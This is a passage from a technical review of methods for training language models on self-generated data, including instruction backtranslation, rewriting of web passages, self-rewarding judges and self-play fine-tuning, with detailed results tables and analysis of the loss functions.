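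These win rates are not corrected for length, and Humpback was trained on web responses about 55% longer than the seeds, so length may explain part of its lead. Paid human evaluators also preferred Humpback to Guanaco and LIMA in side-by-side comparisons, so the lead is unlikely to be entirely an artefact of the judge.

Humpback's gains were largest on the kinds of prompts for which the web has the most material. On 41 of 251 test prompts, Humpback beat the baseline and the seed-only model did not. Of these 41, 15 asked for information, 15 for advice, six for a piece of writing and two for a recipe, while only three involved reasoning. In the published example of improved mathematical reasoning, Humpback's answer is still wrong. The problem asks for the speed of a man who jogs twice around a three-mile course in 45 minutes, which is 8 miles per hour. The seed-only model answered 4 and Humpback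 answered 13.33, although Humpback did count both laps and the seed-only model did not.

### An imperfect selector

To evaluate the selector, one of the researchers hand-labelled 250 candidate pairs and rated about 50 as high quality. Precision is the share of selected pairs that were rated high quality, and recall is the share of high-quality pairs that the selector finds. For each selector, Li and colleagues also trained a 7B model on 100 selected pairs and measured the model's win rate.

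| Selector | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward model, first round | 0.44 | 0.09 | 35.7% |
| Forward model, second round | 0.52 | 0.44 | 37.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 41.0% |

In the first round, the forward model selected only about ten of the 250 pairs, of which four or five were good. In the second, it selected about 42, of which about 22 were good. The rise in recall is too large to be due to chance, but the rise in precision may not be, since the first round's precision is based on only about ten pairs. The win rates have standard errors of about three points, so they don't show that the second round's selection made a better training set.

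The selection was still useful. Choosing pairs at random would have given a precision of 0.20, so the forward model more than doubled the share of good pairs. Low recall did little harm because the good passages it missed were free, and half a million candidates left plenty of others. Many of the errors were probably mild. If the second-round precision held for the whole collection, about 20,000 of the 41,821 selected pairs would fall short of the researcher's standard, but such a pair can still contain a relevant, fluent answer in the wrong voice. The web tag may have limited the damage by letting the model associate that voice with the tag instead of with every reply.

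The comparison with GPT-4 also suggests that many such errors do little harm in training. GPT-4's selections had twice the precision of the first-round model's, yet they raised the win rate by only about five points. The test used only 100 training pairs, though, and errors could matter more among 40,000.

### How much human data the method used

Li and colleagues' results table lists Humpback as using about 3,000 annotated examples out of 45,000. That count is correct, but people also wrote the responses in the other 42,000. The selected web passages contain about 70 million characters, roughly 20 times as many as the seed responses. Human choices had also narrowed the source before any model scored it, since ClueWeb favours popular, highly linked pages. The method avoids the cost of commissioning answers but still needs a great deal of human writing.

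The seeds therefore mainly supplied examples of how instructions pair with responses and a standard for judging those pairs. The content of the responses came from the web. The generated instructions were often requests for articles, recipes and product descriptions, whereas the seeds leaned towards essays, scripts, stories and code. The standard also came partly from the five-point scale that the researchers wrote, and their experiments do not separate the scale's effect from that of the seeds.

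It is less clear that Humpback learned facts from the web passages. With no examples in the prompt, training raised the 65B model's MMLU score from 54.8 to 59.0. But the base model, without this training, scored 63.4 when the prompt included five examples. The training may mostly have made the model's existing knowledge easier to use.

### A seed set without safety examples

Li and colleagues did not deliberately include examples of how to handle harmful requests in either the seeds or the web passages, so they tested Humpback on 30 potentially sensitive prompts. It tended to answer cautiously or refuse. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it declined and suggested earplugs.

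The system prompt from the seed data tended to produce safer responses than the alternatives. Some of this caution may have come from the Open Assistant volunteers, whose replies could include refusals even though nobody selected the replies for that purpose. The prompt with the best win rate, which combined both sentences, was therefore not the safest.

The check is weak evidence of safety. Li and colleagues describe a tendency but give no failure rate, and even 30 safe answers out of 30 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. They also found that Humpback recognised biased statements more accurately than the base model (60.3% against 50.0%), but they caution that its own responses could be just as biased.

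### Rewriting the web passages

*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) addressed the problem that raw web text reads awkwardly as a reply. Three of the researchers had worked on the original method. The team kept its 3,200 seeds, backward model and scoring, and took passages from Dolma, an open web collection. They then prompted Llama-2-70B-chat to rewrite each passage as an answer to its instruction, copying where possible and adding no facts.

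The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval. The 7B models were trained on 12,800 pairs and the 70B models on 51,200, except that only 41,800 ClueWeb pairs were available.

| Training pairs | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| ClueWeb, selected (original method) | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| Dolma, selected | 71.7% | 87.4% |
| Dolma, rewritten | 73.4% | 90.5% |
| Dolma, selected and rewritten | 74.4% | 91.7% |

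Rewriting helped more than selection, perhaps partly because it improves passages that scored low for their voice. A news article on San Jose's light rail scored only 3 as an answer to "Why doesn't anybody ride the train in San Jose?", despite its many relevant facts. The rewritten version turns most of those facts into a direct reply. After rewriting, selection added only about one point, which is within the test's sampling error.

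Llama-2-70B-chat was trained on far more human annotation than the seeds contain, so the improvement could simply come from distillation. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues had the same model answer 25,600 of the instructions without the passages. Training on these answers gave a win rate of 87.6%, against 90.2% for rewritten passages, so the web text contributed something. The rewrites were not always faithful to the passages. In one published example, a single sentence announcing Apple's purchase of Shazam became a full press release, with invented quotations from the heads of both companies.

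*REInstruct* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested the contribution of the web text in another way. LLaMA 7B trained on about 3,000 Open Assistant seeds had a win rate of 61.7%, and adding 8,000 rewritten web passages raised it to 63.8%. When the seed-trained model instead answered the same kind of generated instructions from its own knowledge, the win rate fell to 59.8%. New instructions alone were therefore not enough, and the model needed better responses than it could already write.

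A model trained on about 3,000 seeds also rewrites text poorly. Chen and colleagues got a win rate of only 56.6% when they used one as the rewriter, so they trained a separate rewriting model on 4,000 examples from ChatGPT. Nguyen and colleagues found that their forward model rewrote passages less well than Llama-2-70B-chat. So rewriting, the step that helped most, depended on a stronger model and the hidden human input used to build it.

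In *Kun*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) avoided an outside rewriter by starting with a much larger seed set of 26,000 hand-annotated Chinese pairs and using the model trained on them to refine the web responses. Human annotators rated 66% of the outputs excellent and 10% failures, with large differences between sources. Because *Kun* changed the language, the base model and the seed set together, this result doesn't show how many seeds a competent rewriter needs.

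### What became of the seed-trained selector

Later researchers have kept the practice of writing instructions for existing text, but many have changed or replaced the selector. Nguyen and colleagues kept the selector almost unchanged, using a 70B forward model to score the pairs. The model returned a valid score only 88% of the time and gave the top score to 13.6% of pairs.

Zheng and colleagues thought the original method was limited by the seed model's ability to recognise good data. They also found that giving each pair a single score wasted material, because a good passage could be discarded for having a poor instruction. Their model therefore scores only the instruction and repairs the response afterwards.

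Chen and colleagues chose passages by simple rules instead of the model's scores. For example, a passage needs four to ten paragraphs that begin with an imperative verb or a present participle, which favours how-to guides. They also reran the original method with a 7B model on C4, a free web collection, and reported a win rate of 49.2%, below the 61.7% for seeds alone.

This conflicts with Li and colleagues' results, and the choice of web collection probably does not explain the conflict. When Nguyen and colleagues selected 3,200 pairs from C4 with their 70B forward model, a 7B model trained on them won 66.8% of comparisons, compared with 68.0% when the pairs came from ClueWeb. A 7B model may be too weak to label and select the data. However, Chen and colleagues report the same 49.2% for their own method without rewriting, on a quarter as many web pairs, so the figure may not come from an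 independent test.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), a separate team, also used a selector trained on seed data in *X-Instruction*, but they explicitly taught it to rate. They had a LLaMA-2-7B model write English instructions for web texts in ten languages, including Urdu, Bengali and Swahili. The seed sets contained about 3,000 pairs per language. Open Assistant had few or no replies in most of these languages, so the team used Google Translate to produce many of the responses.

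To train the selector, the team built rated examples from the seed pairs. They gave the top rating to an instruction with its own response and the lowest to the same instruction with a response to something else. The middle rating went to responses with parts missing or repeated and to responses written by the current model. Three rounds of selection improved the results in Urdu and Bengali, though the third added little. In a check of 200 pairs per language, 80.7% of the web texts were acceptable responses. "Acceptable" is a looser standard than the "high quality" of the Humpback test, so this figure is not comparable with that test's precision of 0.52.

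Other methods need no seed pairs for training. *MURI* (2024) combines machine translation with an English model prompted with a few examples to write instructions, so it can be used in languages the model handles badly. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025), discussed in a later section, starts without seeds. It criticises backtranslation for inheriting the seed set's biases and discarding much of what it generates.

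Two methods from 2026 go well beyond 3,200 pairs and a score out of five. *FineInstructions* (Patel and Raffel, 2026) matches about 18 million templates, made from real users' queries, to human-written documents. This yields billions of training pairs, enough to train a model from scratch on instructions and answers alone. When trained on equal amounts of text, these models did better than conventionally pretrained ones on tests of free-form responses. The templates draw on so many real queries that a model no longer has to invent what users might ask from a few thousand examples.

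*HSS-Synth* (2026), a method for the humanities and social sciences, keeps a selection step but changes the test. A model answers the generated instruction, and a checker compares this answer with the original text. If the main points differ, the instruction probably doesn't fit the passage. For the diamond passage, an answer that left out the emerald cut would count against the pair. This tests the match more directly than a general quality score does, but it could also reject a passage for containing something the answering model doesn't know. Such passages are among the best reasons to use web text.

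## Human rankings that teach a model to judge

Li and colleagues had their seed-trained model score web passages without training it on examples of scoring. Yuan and colleagues used a seed set for self-rewarding language models that contains both 3,200 demonstrations of good answers and 1,630 demonstrations of judging. A model trained on both then scores its own answers and learns from the scores. A model wrote all the judging demonstrations, but they depend on human rankings from Open Assistant.

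### From a ranking to a judging example

A judging example pairs a long prompt with a short evaluation. The prompt contains an instruction, one response to it and a five-point scale. A response earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. A fourth point requires a clear and comprehensive answer from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth requires expert knowledge and no superfluous text. The evaluation justifies the score in up to 100 words and ends with the total.

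Open Assistant's volunteers had ranked replies but had not written justifications or scores in this form. Yuan and colleagues therefore had Llama 2 70B write both, after training it on the 3,200 demonstrations. They kept its evaluations only if the scores ranked the replies in the same order as the volunteers had.

Suppose a user asks how to keep bread fresh, and volunteers have ranked three replies from best to worst. Reply A advises wrapping the loaf and freezing whatever will last more than a few days. Reply B just recommends a bread bin. Reply C argues confidently and at length for refrigerating the bread, which makes it go stale faster. If the model scores them 5, 3 and 2, its order matches the human one, and all three evaluations become training examples. If it scores them 4, 3 and 5 because of the detail in C, the filter discards all three, even though the model correctly put A above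 B. Yuan and colleagues do not say how they treated tied scores.

The human rankings thus serve as a filter for evaluations whose justifications and scores come from the model. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would have passed as easily as 5, 3 and 2, so the model cannot learn from the rankings how good an answer must be to earn a 4. The filter also doesn't test the justifications, so an evaluation that ranks A first for its friendly tone passes along with one that identifies the mistake in C. Some guesses also pass, since three different scores assigned at random match the human order one time in six.

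The most common score was 4, so the researchers discarded some evaluations with that score to even out the distribution. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

### One round of training

Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations and judging examples produces the first model, M1. Learning to judge did not noticeably affect the quality of its answers. In a direct comparison with a model trained on the demonstrations alone, M1 won 30.5% of the time and lost 30.9%, and the rest were ties.

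At the start of each round, Llama 2-Chat 70B then writes new instructions, using a prompt and filters taken from Self-Instruct. M1 samples four responses to each instruction and scores every response three times. The program averages the three scores because the model may score the same response differently each time. Averaging also makes ties rarer, since three whole numbers can average 3.67 or 4.33 as well as 4.

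The response with the highest average score becomes the preferred response in a preference pair, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. For example, if the averages are 4.33, 4, 4 and 3.33, the first response is paired with the last and the other two go unused. If all four averages are equal, the instruction yields no pair. Training M1 on these pairs with DPO produces M2, and repeating the process with M2 produces M3. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. None of these pairs is designed to teach judging, so the model gets no more judging examples after the seed stage.

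Llama 2-Chat is also the main source of hidden human input in the loop. Yuan and colleagues tried replacing it with their own models, M1, M2 and M3. Each wrote novel instructions in all 30 trials, but M2 and M3 often went on to answer them, so a program would have to cut off the extra text. The researchers inspected the instructions by hand but did not do a full training run on them.

The rejected responses were essential. In another experiment, the researchers gathered 11,254 responses that the model had given a perfect 5 and added them to the demonstrations for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the demonstrations-only model and lost 30%, so the extra data brought no improvement.

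### How far the judge agrees with people

Yuan and colleagues tested each model's scores against human rankings kept out of training. The second column gives the share of response pairs that the model ordered as people did. The third gives the share of responses the model scored 5 that people had ranked first, and the fourth gives the share of instructions for which the model's full ranking matched the human one.

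| Model | Pairs | Fives ranked first | Whole order | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 65.1% | 39.6% | 10.1% | 0.233 |
| M1 (with judging examples) | 78.7% | 41.5% | 13.1% | 0.253 |
| M2 | 80.4% | 44.3% | 14.3% | 0.315 |
| M3 | 81.7% | 43.2% | 14.3% | 0.324 |

The judging examples raised pairwise agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added 1.7 and 1.3. With 541 test examples and an average of 2.85 responses per instruction, the test probably contains around 500 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of nearly two points. That error is much smaller than the gain from the judging examples but larger than either gain from self-training. However, most of the other measures also rose during self-training.

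The judge looks weaker on those other measures. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties a pairwise agreement of 78.7% would correspond to a τ of about 0.57, but M1's τ was 0.253. Guessing would put three untied responses in the right order about 17% of the time, but M3 did so only 14.3% of the time. This is probably because the judge often gives two responses the same score, which lowers both measures but may not lower its pairwise agreement.

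A perfect score is also only weak evidence that humans prefer a response. Responses that M3 scored 5 were the human favourite 43.2% of the time, compared with about 35% for responses picked at random. This may be why training on responses scored 5 did not help. A large difference between two scores is probably more informative than a high score alone, and the preference pairs use that difference.

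The wording of the scoring prompt mattered more than the judging examples. Yuan and colleagues also tried the scale that Li and colleagues had used for web passages, which describes five levels of quality and has the judge choose one. With that prompt, the demonstrations-only model agreed with people on 26.6% of pairs, and its scores had a weak negative correlation with the human rankings (Spearman −0.18). With the additive scale, the same model agreed on 65.1% of pairs, a gain nearly three times as large as the gain from 1,630 judging examples.

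Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additive scale is easier to apply because it breaks one difficult choice into several smaller ones. The older scale may also have suited its original purpose better, since its emphasis on sounding like an assistant helps to sort web pages but may not distinguish between two replies that volunteers wrote as an assistant. The researchers picked the additive prompt after trying several, and the published comparison uses the same test rankings as the main results, so 65.1% may be slightly too high. They did not test whether judging examples could have improved results with the older prompt.

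### The loop without judging examples

Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop from the demonstrations-only model, with the same number of new instructions. This model sometimes failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give were usually 4. Responses with equal scores do not form a preference pair. The first round therefore yielded 541 usable pairs (unrelated to the 541 test examples) and the second 429, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment. Both rounds still improved the model, but it fell far behind M2 and M3, and the gap widened in the second round.

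This shows that the judging examples are useful, but not how much of their value comes from people. They taught the model the output format and, because the researchers had removed some of the 4s, a wider spread of scores. Examples without human rankings could teach both. The main experiment also had about seven times as many pairs in the first round and sixteen times as many in the second, so quantity alone could explain much of its lead. A fairer test of the rankings would train another judge on evaluations that had the same format and spread of scores but hadn't been checked against the human order. Yuan and colleagues do not report such a test.

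### Better answers or longer ones

Yuan and colleagues hoped for "a kind of virtuous circle", in which training on self-scored pairs makes the model better at following instructions. Judging a response is also an instruction-following task, so the model should become a better judge too and produce better pairs for the next round. If any step fails, the model may still improve for a while, but the improvement will not sustain itself.

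Answers appeared to improve substantially from M1 to M3. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3, which put M3 ahead of Claude 2 (17.19%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, M2 won 55.5% and lost 11.7% against M1, and M3 won 47.7% and lost 12.5% against M2.

But the average response grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552, and these win rates aren't corrected for length. Some of the researchers also compared responses to 50 instructions blind, and agreed with GPT-4 about which rounds did better. This makes it less likely that the gains were due entirely to GPT-4's judging, although people may favour longer answers too.

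Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, reran the method on smaller models and reported both versions of the win rate. These are their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Stage | Raw win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 16.14% | 23.52% | 1,549 |
| Round 1 | 26.09% | 26.74% | 1,916 |
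| Round 2 | 27.20% | 24.82% | 2,446 |
| Round 3 | 28.44% | 24.01% | 2,871 |

The corrected win rate rose about three points in the first round, then fell most of the way back over the next two while the raw win rate kept rising. Mistral-7B, a weaker starting model, followed the same pattern, with corrected win rates of 10.65%, 12.58%, 11.37% and 10.74%. These models have a tenth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, so the results do not show how M3 would have scored after correction. But they are evidence that a steady rise in the raw win rate over three rounds can hide a decline in the corrected one.

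Mathematics and reasoning improved less than other subjects. M3 did not improve on the earlier models on AlpacaEval's mathematical and logical questions. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, the average for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 between M1 and M3, while the average for the other subjects rose from 8.55 to 9.10. The first gain is smaller in points but not relative to its starting score. In reasoning alone, M3 scored 4.80, below the demonstrations-only model's 5.30, though MT-Bench has only 80 questions across eight categories.

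Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak results to the seed set, because Open Assistant contains relatively few reasoning tasks and the new instructions imitate it. The judge may be another cause. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o assess mathematical work, and its agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two individual steps.

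They also ran ordinary self-rewarding on mathematical questions only, starting from a seed set of mathematical solutions. Over three rounds, the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 51.9 to 53.1 for a 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 57.1 to 55.8 for a 72-billion-parameter one. Adding more mathematics to the seed set was evidently not enough to improve both models.

M3 was also less accurate than M1 on seven of nine standard benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 72.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. It stayed at about 69.3% on MMLU. Yuan and colleagues regard the results as roughly stable and point out that the benchmarks are very different from the seed instructions. They did not evaluate safety.

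### Whether the judge improves with the model

M3's agreement with human rankings was three points higher than M1's, which modestly supports the idea that judging improves along with answering. Zhou and colleagues studied a smaller model and found much less reason for confidence. They compared the judge's scores with the implicit reward that DPO creates inside the same model. This reward is $\beta$ times $s(y)$ in the DPO loss, so it is higher for responses that training has made more likely. If the loop works as intended, the implicit reward and the judge should prefer the same responses.

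In Mistral-7B, the judge and the implicit reward disagreed on 49.5% of new pairs after the first round and 52.5% after the third, about as often as they would by chance. They also disagreed on 48% to 50% of the pairs the model had just trained on. The implicit reward should closely follow the previous round's judge on those pairs, so Zhou and colleagues infer that the updated judge was contradicting many of the verdicts used to train it. A better judge would correct some of its earlier mistakes, but this one was no better than guessing on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better answer. It was accurate on only about 50% of the pairs it could decide, compared with about 60% for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

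Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, work out when training on answers should help the judge. The same parameters $\theta$ produce both the answers and the verdicts. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss used to train the answers, $\eta$ the size of the training step, and $L_{\text{judge}}$ a loss that rises as judging gets worse. For a small step,

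$$L_{\text{judge}}(\theta-\eta g)\approx L_{\text{judge}}(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla L_{\text{judge}}(\theta),\,g\rangle$$

If the inner product in the last term is positive, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and a step that improves the answers also improves the judge. If enough wrong labels push $g$ the other way, the product becomes negative and the same step makes the judge worse, and that judge then supplies the labels for the next round. The argument covers only a single step, and Zhu and colleagues leave a proof for many rounds to future work.

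They also measured how often a model's verdicts on its own answers matched those of GPT-5, which stood in for a human judge. For Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions, agreement rose from 84.8% to 91.1% over three rounds, and the share of answers that GPT-5 accepted rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. The judge appears to have improved, though agreement may have risen partly because there were fewer bad answers to miss. By the end, a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with GPT-5 92.2% of the time.

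### When the loop amplifies errors

To test how much the judge's accuracy matters, Zhu and colleagues changed some of its labels before training the same Llama model. The share of acceptable answers reached 95.6% when they corrected wrong labels, but the gains soon disappeared when they made some correct labels wrong. With initial agreement at 80.6%, three rounds raised the share by just 0.3 points, and at 72.1% they lowered it by 13.3 points. At 17.0%, the share fell from 89.9% to 11.6%. These thresholds are not a general rule, because gains turned into losses at a different point for a smaller model. They are also not comparable with the 78.7% in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, which is how often a judge ordered pairs as people did.

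A second version of the experiment kept the judge frozen while the answering model learned. Both versions had the same first round, so any later difference came from updating the judge. When initial agreement was 72.1%, the share of acceptable answers fell after that round by 12.8 points with the updated judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. When initial agreement was 17.0%, it fell by 48.8 points with the updated judge and 6.0 points with the frozen one. Wrong labels did some harm in the first round, but most of the later harm came from updating the judge.

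The loop can fail even when nobody tampers with the labels. In an ordinary run with Llama-3.2-3B, the share of acceptable answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds, and agreement with GPT-5 fell from 71.8% to 44.4%. Zhu and colleagues then repeated the run while limiting changes to the model's judging. They calculated which parameter changes would most affect its verdicts on 16 fixed question-answer pairs, and halved the part of every update that lay in those directions. The share of acceptable answers then ended at 84.4%, so changes in judging had evidently caused much of the collapse. Even with the restriction, though, the loop left the model with a smaller share of acceptable answers than it had at the start.

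A better judge may still produce poorer training pairs if the answers become too similar in quality. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) explains that after several rounds, a model tends to give consistently high-scoring responses, which leaves little contrast between the best and the worst. Taking the rejected response from an earlier version of the model restores the contrast, and this change alone gave better results than ordinary self-rewarding. Meta-Rewarding, a variant in which the model also judges its own judgments, likewise starts from ranked human responses, and its gains slow in later rounds, according to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026).

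Theory offers a more optimistic picture, though of a different kind of reward. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. They describe the starting model by

$$\kappa_0=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $y^*(x)$ is its most likely response to instruction $x$. If that response always has a probability of 1 in 1,000, $\kappa_0$ is 1,000. In the worst case, the failure rate after one round is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $|\Pi|$ the number of models that training could select. An unconfident model therefore needs a great deal of data to succeed in one round. Over many rounds, the influence of $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially.

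Failure here means the trained model gives its own favourite response a probability of one half or less. The definition does not refer to human preferences or correctness, so a model that becomes confidently wrong counts as a success. The result explains how repeated training can make a model more consistent with itself, but it does not show that a judge trained on a poor seed set will come to agree with people.

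### A judge seeded with 500 human choices

Zhou and colleagues used the disagreement between the two internal rewards to improve the loop. Their judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one. To train it, they took 500 human preference pairs from the second Open Assistant release and put each pair into four prompts, using two wordings and both orders of the responses, for a total of 2,000 judging examples. People supplied the correct verdicts for these examples, whereas Yuan and colleagues used human rankings to filter verdicts and reasons that a model had written.

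The two seed sets are closer in size than they look, because the 1,630 examples of Yuan and colleagues include nearly three responses per instruction and so may have come from only about 600 instructions. The newer experiment also used larger models to prepare its training data. For their rerun of ordinary self-rewarding, Zhou and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score the human pairs and kept the evaluations in which the human favourite scored higher. The starting demonstrations for Mistral-7B also included 5,000 from Alpaca, whose answers an OpenAI model wrote.

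During training, the judge and the implicit reward both assess each new pair of responses. The loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbf{1}[\text{the two rewards agree}]\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

where the first factor is 1 if both prefer the same response and 0 otherwise. The model therefore learns preferences only from pairs on which they agree. When either reward is more than 70% confident, the consistency term pulls the other towards it. The term also penalises indecision, since the two rewards could otherwise agree by rating every pair 50–50. A separate penalty for length, introduced in the later rounds, counters the preference for longer responses.

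Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92% over three rounds. It ended at 10.74% with ordinary self-rewarding and at 15.91% with training that used Skywork, a strong external reward model. Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 22.06% to 34.83% in two rounds, and a third added only 0.2 points. Responses still became longer, but because the win rates are corrected for length, this probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

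The judging seeds did not always help. In another version of the loop, Zhou and colleagues chose the pairs by the implicit reward alone, without any judging examples. Mistral-7B, a weak model, reached 14.15% this way, which was better than it did with the judge in ordinary self-rewarding.

On RewardBench, the preferences on which a model's two rewards agreed were more accurate than those of either reward alone, although agreement doesn't guarantee that either is right, because both could share a bias. How much each part of the method contributes is harder to establish. In the third round for Mistral-7B, removing the consistency term lowered the final win rate from 24.92% to 22.69%, and removing the selection of agreed pairs lowered it to 22.43%. Both versions still did much better than ordinary self-rewarding.

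### Judging one step at a time

Zhang and colleagues replaced the human ranking of answers with machine comparisons of single steps in a mathematical solution. They trained Qwen2.5-72B on PRM800K, a dataset of labelled reasoning steps, to estimate whether a step is good. A tree search then generated alternative next steps for partly solved problems, and the trained model picked the best and worst. OpenAI's o1 compared the two in both orders and explained its choice. A comparison entered the seed set only if o1 chose the same step both times and that choice matched the Qwen model's.

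This procedure has the same structure as Yuan and colleagues' procedure. One source provides a ranking, another writes a verdict with reasons, and a filter keeps the cases in which they agree. Here, though, a trained model provides the ranking, and a much stronger model than the student writes the reasons. The procedure produced 4,679 judging examples, 500 of which served as a test set. The demonstrations were 28,889 existing solutions that o1 had divided into steps.

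In each round, the model proposes six next steps and compares them with one another. The step with the most wins becomes part of the solution, and the steps with the most and fewest wins form a preference pair for DPO. If all six have the same number of wins, the program goes back one step and tries again. The three rounds used 400, 800 and 1,200 questions.

Over the three rounds, the average score on the six mathematics tests rose from 51.3 to 55.7 for the 7B model and from 55.9 to 60.6 for the 72B model. The seed stage had raised the scores more, from 36.1 to 51.3 for the 7B model and from 48.6 to 55.9 for the 72B model. Much of the 72B model's gain over the three rounds came from two small competitions, AIME 2024 (up 10 points) and AMC 2023 (up 12.5 points), where it gave eight more correct answers in all. Its gains on the other four tests were between 0.8 and 2.3 points. The 7B model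 improved more broadly, including by 3.8 points on MATH, a large collection of competition problems.

The judge's accuracy hardly changed during these rounds. With three examples in the prompt, the 7B base model judged 57.2% of the 500 test comparisons correctly. Its accuracy was 92.8% after the seed stage and 92.2% at the end. For the 72B model, the figures were 73.4%, 95.6% and 95.6%. Zhang and colleagues see a slight dip and recovery in the intermediate results, but the changes are too small to distinguish from chance in a test of this size. The test comparisons passed through the same filter as the training examples, so high accuracy means agreement with o1 and the step-rating model, which may share some errors.

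The models' answers therefore improved while their judging stayed about the same, which suggests that a loop can make progress for a few rounds without the judge improving, if the judge is accurate from the start. The judge may still have influenced the style of the solutions. On MATH, the 72B model's average solution went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average length of a step rose from 61 to 97, so the total length barely changed. Zhang and colleagues link this partly to the model's preferences as a judge.

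## Demonstrations as a fixed target

When a model judges its own training data, errors in its judging can spread through the loop. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) removes the judge. Its method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), starts with a fixed set of demonstrations and a model already fine-tuned on them. In each round, the model writes its own response to every instruction in the set. Each response is paired with the corresponding demonstration, with the demonstration as the preferred response and the model's as the rejected one. Training on these pairs produces the model used in the next round.

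One instruction in the data asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about lacking current data and names buses as historically the most popular choice. The starting model wrote that 55% of commuters used cars, 23% used public transport, 12% used bikes and 10% walked, and it may well have invented these figures. After one round of training, the model's response also included a disclaimer about lacking current data and gave no percentages. SPIN labels a response only by its origin, so if most commuters in Southampton do drive, the training penalized a response that had the main point right.

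### The game behind the loss

Chen and colleagues derive their loss from a game between two versions of the same language model. The main player, which is the version in training, $p_\theta$, has to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own responses. The opponent, which is the version from the start of the round, $p_t$, has to write responses that pass for demonstrations.

The main player gives every response a score $f(x,y)$, which should be higher for the demonstration $y$ than for the model's response $y'$. Training minimises the average of

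$$\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big),\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

This loss is $\log 2$ when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as the demonstration's score rises further above the other. Chen and colleagues rejected the simpler choice of $\ell(z)=-z$ because it has no lower bound, so training could keep widening the gap indefinitely.

The next opponent should earn the highest average score, minus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for departing from $p_t$. The best distribution for this purpose is

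$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(f(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

As in the derivation of DPO, solving for the score gives $f=\lambda\log(p/p_t)$, apart from a term that cancels. If the main player uses only scores of this form, the parameters that define its best score also define the best new opponent. One training run therefore updates both players, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

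This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, the demonstration as the preferred response and the model from the start of the round as the reference. Unlike DPO, SPIN needs only demonstrations, so no one has to compare responses. It also replaces both the rejected responses and the reference model in every round, while standard DPO trains once against one reference model. Chen and colleagues also allow other loss functions in place of $\ell$, most of which remove the resemblance to DPO.

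### Where training comes to rest

The main theorem describes when a further round would change nothing. Let $p_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution the demonstrations come from. Chen and colleagues assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly, and that $\ell$ is convex and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. If $p_t$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$, no other model has a lower loss for any value of $\lambda$, but if they differ, another model has a lower loss for at least one value of $\lambda$.

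The first half of the theorem relies on symmetry. When demonstrations and model responses come from the same distribution, a score difference of $z$ is as likely as one of $-z$. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, the loss of an unchanged model. For the second half, Chen and colleagues show that a model matching the demonstrations has a lower loss than an unchanged one if $\lambda$ is small enough.

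They conclude that training stops only when the model matches the demonstrations. The theorem does identify the right resting point, but it doesn't show that repeated rounds lead there. For that, a second result is more useful. If each round reaches the lowest possible loss, and the model can represent the outcome, then

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

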